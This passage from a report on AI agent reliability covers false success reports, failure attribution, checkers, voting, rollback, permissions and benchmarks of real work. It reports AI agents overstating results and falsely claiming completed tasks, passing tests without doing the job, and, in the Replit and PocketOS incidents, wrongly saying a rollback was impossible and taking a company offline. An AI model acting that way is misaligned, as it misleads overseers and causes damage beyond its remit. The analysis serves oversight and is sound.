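Training also seems to help more than Liu and colleagues suggest. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to imitate how they behaved when given complete instructions, and to hold off answering while details were still arriving. It concludes from tests on five models that this kind of failure is "largely closeable". The tests used only about 100 instructions per task, and at least two of the models were small versions of Llama.

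Laban and colleagues recommend that someone whose chat has gone wrong collect all the requirements into one message and start a new conversation. An agent can't start again so easily, because its history also records what it has found and done. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) tested several ways of cleaning up GPT-5-mini's history on 20 customer-service tasks for a telephone company. The agent solved 53% of the tasks with its full history, but none when a method removed its own earlier turns along with the tool results. Limited restarts with a briefing gave 48%, but the test was too small to treat this as different from 53%. A restart also doesn't undo a cancellation the agent has already made on a wrong guess.

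An agent can, however, look up some of what the user left out. If the customer has only one Friday flight, the agent can tell from the bookings database which flight to cancel.

### Deciding when the job is done

A chatbot's answer is usually the whole product, so the reader can judge it directly, but an agent's final message is a report on work done elsewhere and may be false.

How much a user can learn from such a report depends on how the agent describes its failures. Let p be the agent's success rate and f the share of its failed runs that it reports as successes. If it always reports real successes correctly, then

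P(success | reported success) = p / (p + (1 − p) f)

GPT-6 Astra's success rate on ShellBench was 62.5%. If an agent with that rate reported every run as a success, its reports would give the user no new information, and each would have a 62.5% chance of being true. If it admitted half of its failures, 77% of its success reports would be true, and if it admitted nine in ten, 94% would be. Better reporting can therefore help a user as much as a large gain in ability.

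In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), two models overstated their results when they wrote up a research task. They had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, using experiments that cost thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

OpenAI measured false reports on a larger scale when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its measure of deception included false claims to have completed a task. In conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, the deception rate was 4.8% for o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. OpenAI explains that a model can learn during training to claim success because the claim earns a reward. These rates describe conversations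 with two models that are now old, so they don't show how often a current agent makes a false report at the end of a long run.

An agent may also be unable to tell whether it has succeeded. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of ten agents that made several attempts at each task and could not reliably identify which attempt had worked. This limits the value of a high pass@k, because if an agent succeeds in one of five attempts but can't identify which, the user still has to find it.

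An agent can also do harm by wrongly reporting that something can't be done. If Lemkin had believed Replit's agent when it said a rollback was impossible, the records might have stayed lost.

The best reply to these difficulties is that an agent can check its work before it reports, and its claims are often easy to test. Anyone with access to the payment system can see in seconds whether a $210 refund went out, while finding a mistake in an essay on fare law may require an expert. But this depends on the quality of the test, since an agent can pass a test without doing the job, as reviewers found on METR's longest tasks.

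### Reading a long run and explaining a failure

The 834,000-token history that Li and colleagues examined is about 625,000 words long. Reading it all at 250 words a minute would take about 42 hours. A company whose staff have other work could not check every run this way.

Preventing a failed run from happening again requires finding out why it failed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this. People first marked the decisive error in failed runs from 127 teams of agents, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Models then read the records and tried to find the same error. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than guessing. The models included o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which are much weaker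 than those of late 2026, so the percentages are probably out of date.

Some of the difficulty would remain with a better model. Suppose the airline's agent refunds $240 instead of $210. In step 4, the harness cuts off the line of the fare rules that mentions the $30 fee. In step 5, the agent doesn't notice the cut and offers the customer $240, and in step 6 it pays. Correcting any of these steps would prevent the error. The definition picks out step 4, which is a fault in the harness, but a developer could reasonably want to fix the model's behaviour in step 5 as well. To confirm that either change works, the developer would have to rerun the task several times from the changed step, because runs differ by chance.

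Cuadron and colleagues use a simpler rule. They compare the failed run with a successful run of the same task and look for the first action that differs. This requires no judgement about causes, but the difference can be harmless, such as reading the fare rules before the booking. The hardest tasks may also have no successful run to compare with.

Researchers don't yet share a vocabulary for agent failures. Albayaydh and colleagues found more than sixty named categories of error in 27 papers and merged them into six groups, but acknowledged that another team might group them differently. A company that wants to know whether its agent makes planning errors more often than other agents do may find that no two studies count them the same way.

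Yet a failed agent run leaves more evidence than a wrong answer does. If a chatbot states the wrong refund amount, its developers may have only the prompt and the reply. An agent's record shows the text of the rules it read and what it did next. A reviewer can also save time by reading only the steps that change something, about one in six on τ-bench. In the example above, that reviewer would see the $240 payment but would need to go back to step 4 to see why it was wrong. The reviewer would also miss errors of omission, such as a promised refund that the agent never paid.

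### What an agent can do that a single answer cannot

Unlike a model that answers once, an agent can look up a fact, run a calculation or test a program, and then correct itself. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it reported the model's scores with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, and AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students.

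| Test | Without tools | With tools | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 24.8% | 35.2% (Python and web search) | 14% |
| AIME 2025 | 94.6% | 99.6% (Python) | 93% |

The tools removed nearly all the errors in the competition, where a short program can often compute or check an answer. They removed far fewer on the exam, where a model may not know what to search for or how to judge what it finds. Web search can also find a benchmark's answers, as happened with GAIA, so part of the gain on the exam could come from finding the answers online.

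Tools don't always help. ReAct, for example, scored slightly lower than reasoning alone on HotpotQA. An outside check on the result seems to help more dependably than extra information. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark whose travel plans must satisfy many conditions at once, GPT-4 produced a fully correct plan 0.6% of the time, according to Albayaydh and colleagues. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and reasoning models combined with outside programs that checked their plans reached about 65%. These studies used different models, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the checkers.

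For many tasks, such as cancelling a flight, there is no single-answer version to compare with.

A rough calculation shows when the advantage outweighs the difficulties. Let V be the value of a correct result, p₁ the success rate of a single answer and pₐ the success rate of an agent. Let D be the average damage from a failed agent run, and assume that people can ignore a wrong answer at no cost. The agent is the better choice if

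pₐV − (1 − pₐ)D > p₁V

which gives

D < V(pₐ − p₁) / (1 − pₐ)

Suppose a correctly handled refund saves the airline $10 of staff time, the agent succeeds 90% of the time, and a single answer can't do the job. The agent is worth using if its failures cost less than $90 on average. Overpaying a customer by $30 is within that limit, but cancelling the wrong flight and buying the customer a new $240 ticket is not. At a success rate of 99%, the limit rises to $990.

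By this reasoning, agents are well suited to programming in a separate copy of a project with good tests, where the tools help a lot and a failed attempt does little harm. They also suit research in which the agent only reads, provided that the user can check its sources. If the answer to a question is already in the prompt, as with a baggage allowance in a short policy, pₐ and p₁ are nearly equal and a single answer is cheaper. The case for an agent is weakest when the agent can permanently change live data and nobody can check the change first. At PocketOS, an agent tried to fix a credential mismatch, which might have saved a programmer a few minutes, but the failed attempt took the company offline for 30 hours.

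## How agents are made reliable enough to use

Most measures that make agents usable change the harness rather than the model. Some catch errors before they take effect, and others limit the damage from errors that get through.

### Checking a step and trying again

A checker is anything outside the model's own judgement that tests whether a step or result is correct. For a refund, it could be a few lines of code that subtract the fee from the fare and compare the result with the amount in the agent's tool call. Test suites check programs, and people or other models can check work that has no exact rule. If a step fails the check, the harness has the agent redo it.

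Let e be the chance that a step fails, c the share of failures that the checker catches, and r the chance that the second attempt also fails. If nothing checks the second attempt, the error rate becomes

e′ = e(1 − c) + e × c × r

The first term covers the failures that the checker misses, and the second covers those that it catches but the agent gets wrong again. Suppose a step fails 2% of the time, the checker catches 90% of failures, and the second attempt is as likely to fail as the first. Then

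e′ = 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.00236

The error rate per step falls from 2% to about 0.24%, and the chance of completing 50 steps rises from 36% to 89%. This takes 50 checks and, on average, about one repeated step.

The checker missed most of the remaining errors, so better retries would add little. Even if every retry succeeded, the success rate over 50 steps would be only 90%. A checker that caught 99% of failures would raise it to 97%.

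Checkers also reject some correct steps. If this one rejected 5% of them, the agent would redo about three steps per run instead of one. It would sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, so success over 50 steps would fall from 89% to 85%.

A harness has to check a step before it takes effect. It can reject a $240 refund before the request reaches the payment system, but if it has the agent redo the refund after the payment has gone through, the customer may get two payments.

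### When the retry repeats the mistake

An agent that has misread a fare rule may well misread it again, especially if its first attempt is still in the history. In the table, the checker stays the same and only the chance that the second attempt fails varies.

| Chance that the second attempt fails | Error rate per step | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.24% | 89% |
| 10% | 0.38% | 83% |
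| 50% | 1.1% | 58% |
| 80% | 1.6% | 44% |
| 100% | 2% | 36% |

In the last row, retrying doesn't help, but the checker is still useful because the harness could pass each step it rejects to a member of staff. If staff always got those steps right, success would be 90%, and they would handle about one step per run.

A harness can also make the second attempt less like the first. It can return an error message that identifies the problem, remove the failed attempt from the history, or switch to another model. Removing history may also remove facts the agent needs, and the other model must be tested separately. Different models can also make the same mistake, as they did on the visual questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*.

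### Self-correction with and without outside feedback

Having a model review its own answers would avoid the need for a separate reviewer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 200 school arithmetic problems, review its answers and try again. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two, because the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. When the researchers used the answer key to have the model revise only its wrong answers, accuracy rose to 97.5%. Users have no answer key, so this result shows how much a perfect checker could help.

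The Reflexion experiments of 2023 separated reflection from testing. On 50 hard programming problems, GPT-4 alone solved 60%.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 60% |
| Reflecting on the program without running tests | 52% |
| Running tests without reflecting | 60% |
| Running tests and reflecting on the results | 68% |

Eight points is only four problems, so the experiment is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the arithmetic result. Although the model wrote these tests, running them gave it new information.

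Poor tests can cancel the benefit of Reflexion. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and Reflexion scored 77.1%, below the plain model's 80.1%. Benchmark tests can be weak too. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench came from weak tests or leaked training data. They also list among the field's most important critical findings that self-correction is unreliable without outside grounding.

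Reasoning models much newer than GPT-4 correct some of their own errors as they work. But asking an agent whether it is sure about a $240 refund still gives it no new information, so the check is more informative if the agent fetches the fare rules again.

### Voting over several attempts

If no checker exists, the harness can have the model do a step several times and take the most common answer. Suppose each attempt is wrong 2% of the time, independently. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two attempts are wrong:

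3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 0.12%

Success over 50 steps would be 94%, with three times as many attempts. But voting makes a weak model less accurate. If there are two possible answers and each attempt is wrong 60% of the time, the majority answer from three attempts is wrong 65% of the time.

Shared errors limit the gain here too. Suppose half of the 2% error rate comes from a misleading sentence in the fare rules that the agent misreads on every attempt. Then voting can't bring the error rate below 1%, so success over 50 steps is at most about 60%.

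Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, which is easy for refund amounts but hard for draft contracts. The harness has to hold the vote before the agent acts. To cancel a flight, for example, it prompts the model three times for which flight to cancel, then cancels only the one that wins the vote.

Letting copies of a model discuss a question is not necessarily more accurate than taking a vote among their answers. Huang and colleagues compared the two methods with GPT-3.5, using nine responses per arithmetic problem. Discussion was 83.0% accurate, and voting was 88.2% accurate.

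### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues combined voting with very small steps. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

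The researchers split the task into single moves. Each model call received the strategy and the current position, and returned one move and the new position. No call included a long history, so earlier mistakes could not make new ones more likely. The harness discarded answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, which the researchers treated as signs of confused reasoning. It kept sampling until one answer was k votes ahead of every other.

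If a sample is right with probability p, and all wrong samples agree with one another, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, got about 0.22% of moves wrong. At that rate, the formula gives these chances of completing the whole puzzle:

| Required lead, k | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | practically 0 |
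| 2 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 98.9% |

The system made every move correctly with a required lead of three votes. It needed at least three samples per move, or more than three million in all. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long needs at most slightly more votes per step.

This is strong evidence against the claim that small errors must ruin every long task. But the researchers supplied the strategy, every move had one right answer, and the puzzle's position could be written in a few lines. An ordinary program of about ten lines also solves the puzzle. The airline's 300 storm refunds are similar, since each is a small task with a clear answer. Repairing a large program is different, because much of the difficulty is in working out the steps.

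### What a dependable checker allows

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. If all the agents ran the whole time, they worked a total of about 880,000 hours, or 100 years.

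The agents wrote more than any team of people could have read, but a computer can check the proof. A proof checker accepts a line only if it follows from the axioms and earlier lines under fixed rules, so a wrong attempt only wastes computing time.

Suppose each of 10,000 independent attempts has a 0.1% chance of producing a correct proof. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 99.995%. Without a checker, mathematicians would have to find about ten correct proofs among the 10,000 attempts. With a checker, the system's success rate becomes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

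People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem, though this takes far less reading than the proof does. The checker also can't settle the dispute between the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and OpenAI over who deserves credit for the method.

Models can help make more work checkable. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, translating it into a form a proof checker can read. Few jobs outside mathematics can be checked this way. For example, a program can check the arithmetic of an airline refund exactly, but it cannot prove which flight the customer meant.

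### Saved states and undo

Some errors become apparent only several steps later. If the harness has saved a copy of the files or the database, it can restore that copy and let the agent continue from there. Suppose each of 50 steps fails 2% of the time, a perfect checker tests the work at certain points, and the agent returns to the last saved state after a failed check.

| When the harness checks and saves | Steps needed, on average | Checks needed, on average |
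|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 137 | 2.7 |
| After every 10 steps | 61 | 6.1 |
| After every step | 51 | 51 |

Checking every ten steps avoids most of the repeated work and requires few checks. This interval may be best when each check takes a person ten minutes, but if a program can do the check in a second, the harness can check every step.

Restoring a saved state can't undo everything. A coding agent can go back to yesterday's version of a file, but the airline can't recall an email it has sent. Restoring the airline's whole database to an earlier state would also erase the bookings other customers have made since. Developers can instead write a compensating action, such as rebooking the customer on the same flight, but rebooking works only while the seat is free. Saved copies must also be kept out of the agent's reach, which the backups at PocketOS were not.

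The harness has to correct the agent's history as well. If it restores booking BR52 but leaves "Booking cancelled" in the history, the agent may refund a customer who still has a seat.

### Permissions, sandboxes and approval

Limiting an agent's permissions mostly reduces the damage its errors cause rather than how often they occur. The airline could let its agent read only the logged-in customer's bookings and pay no more than $80 without approval. In the earlier calculation, an agent with a 90% success rate was worth using if its failures cost less than $90 on average, and this cap keeps every overpayment below that amount. However, the $210 refund for BR52 would have to wait for staff approval.

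A sandbox lets the agent act freely on a sealed-off copy of the live system, and a checker or a person then decides which changes to apply to the real one. The airline has to build the copy and keep it up to date. A test payment system may still accept a refund that the real one would reject.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways companies limit what their agents can do. One agent investigates faults in live systems and writes bug reports, but engineers make the repairs. Some agents with write access work in a sandbox, where their changes must pass rule-based checks before going live. Another agent has the same access rights as its user.

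Human approval is practical if people review only the actions that matter. On τ-bench, about one step in six changes something, so a harness that requests approval only before those steps avoids most interruptions. For the airline, reviewing 1,000 refunds a day at a minute each would take almost 17 hours of staff time. If 150 of them exceed $200 and staff review only those, it takes two and a half hours, but nobody checks the other 850. Someone who has approved a hundred correct refunds in a row may also not read the next one closely.

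Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have a second model score its confidence in each response. Experts review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the rest. The random sample shows how often high-confidence responses are wrong. This method works only if confidence is lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and agents' own confidence ratings have improved little at distinguishing the two.

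When a task's steps are always the same, a fixed workflow makes some errors impossible. For example, if ordinary code calculates the refund, the model can't pay $240 instead of $210, because it never writes the amount. But staff may have to handle cases the code doesn't cover, such as a booking made through a travel agency.

### What developers do in practice

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in regular use or on trial and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had such agents.

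Sixteen of the 20 teams used a predefined sequence of steps. One system, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity, and then identifies risks. The model works on its own within each stage but can't change the order. Such systems are workflows with agents at some of the steps. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in a sandbox with strict automatic tests.

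The survey shows similar caution. Of 60 systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Of the 31 respondents who answered a question about checking, 74% relied on people, 52% on another model and 42% on fixed rules; some used more than one. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark for their own system and instead compared versions on live users or relied on feedback.

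Two-thirds of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, which leaves time for checks, retries and votes. Interviewed teams said that agents that took minutes were still about ten times faster than people.

The measures also need maintenance. Pan and colleagues found that a newer model could break prompts and checks designed for the old one, so some teams kept old models running alongside new ones. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 8,710 online discussions among developers. Rules for when an agent should stop accounted for 25.6% of the problems, and software version problems affected more than 23% of projects.

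Pan and colleagues suggest that human oversight may last as a deliberate design choice, even as models improve. Their evidence can't settle this, because they recruited participants largely through their own contacts and events, chose systems that had reached users, and finished before the models of 2026 appeared. *Characterizing Agents in Production* reports the same interviews and survey under another title, so it does not show what has changed since.

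Some companies now give agents much more freedom. By August 2026, agents at Anthropic were working so many more hours than its employees that people could hardly have intervened every ten steps. But much of that work is programming, and Pan and colleagues point out that programmers can check results quickly by compiling code and running tests. An insurer, by contrast, may not learn until months later that an agent assessed a claim wrongly.

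### Three measures of real work

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The 240 projects, in fields including architecture, video, product design and data analysis, took the freelancers about 29 hours each on average. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent in 2025 met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Common faults in the failed projects were poor quality (46%) and incomplete or malformed work (36%).

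In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21%.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the company's own work as the test. It estimates how often agents completed research tasks without human help, with tasks grouped by the time they would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

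| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covers an earlier OpenAI report, notes that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

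The third measure, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, 2026), contains 1,490 tasks taken from work that professionals had already completed in 55 industries. The tasks include parsing a company's annual accounts, laying out a circuit board and preparing instructions for a machine tool. An agent gets a computer with the necessary software and up to five hours. Programs score most of the results, and a model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about results such as video. Many tasks have a precondition that the agent must meet to score above zero. For example, an agent scores zero if its path for a cutting tool would cause a collision, however good the rest of its work is.

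The best combination in the paper was OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, which fully solved 24.0% of the 152 public tasks. This figure is from the October revision, and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) gave 26.2% in July. The researchers divide the tasks into three overlapping tiers of difficulty:

| Tier | Tasks | Fully solved | Average score, with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
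| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7 |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0 |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2 |

Newer models do much better. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 45.9%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6% on version 1.1, which has 122 public tasks. The two versions seem about equally hard, because GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 30.3% of the tasks in version 1.1 and 30.6% of the original 152, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026). If they are equally hard, the best success rate nearly doubled within the year.

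### Why these results differ from ordinary benchmark scores

Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 82% on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, according to Sun and colleagues. It scored 23.3% on the tasks from *Agents' Last Exam* that need only a Linux computer. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the tasks, the scoring and the details of the set-up.

Length is one likely cause. Terminal-Bench tasks take minutes to hours, while those in *Agents' Last Exam* come from projects that took hours to weeks, so errors have more chances to add up. The scoring is also strict about the finished product, just as a client who needs a working circuit board would be. On the Near-Term tier, Codex earned 64.7 points out of 100 on average but fully solved only 38.1% of tasks.

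Specialist knowledge seems to matter even more. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and found that about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Graphical software was the main tool for 34% of the public tasks, but agents often wrote scripts instead of using it. Retrying doesn't help much with these failures, because an agent that doesn't know how engineers normally do a job may make the same wrong choice each time.

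Ordinary benchmarks also cover a narrow range of work. According to Sun and colleagues, SWE-bench covers five of the 55 industries, and the web-browsing benchmark WebArena covers four. *APEX-Agents* (2026), which tests agents on professional services, says existing agent tests are often "narrowly scoped" and "highly contrived". *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) finds that many automatically generated benchmarks capture only simplified fragments of jobs. It recommends more tasks from management and law, and more that involve dealing with other people.

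The gap also appears in time horizons. If the hazard rate is constant, OpenAI's October figures imply a 50% horizon of about three or four hours, while The Information put GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks at about a working week. The comparison is rough because the tasks and time estimates differ and because OpenAI counts a task as failed if a person had to help.

None of the three measures shows what share of all work agents can do. Researchers at OpenAI choose which tasks to hand over, freelance projects are unusually self-contained, and Sun and colleagues deliberately included tasks too hard for current agents. GPT-6 Astra's success rate is about 21% on one measure and 42.6% on another. *READY or Not* (2026) adds that evaluations like these mainly show whether an agent gets the work done, not whether a company can rely on it in operation.

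Even so, an agent that fails more than half the time can be worth using if someone can recognise its failures. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, and running an agent and inspecting its work costs $70. The client hires the freelancer only if the agent's work is unacceptable. At a success rate of 2.5%, the average cost is 70 + 0.975 × 600 = $655, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3%, it is $422. Using the agent saves money once its success rate passes 70/600, or about 12%, if the inspection catches the bad work.
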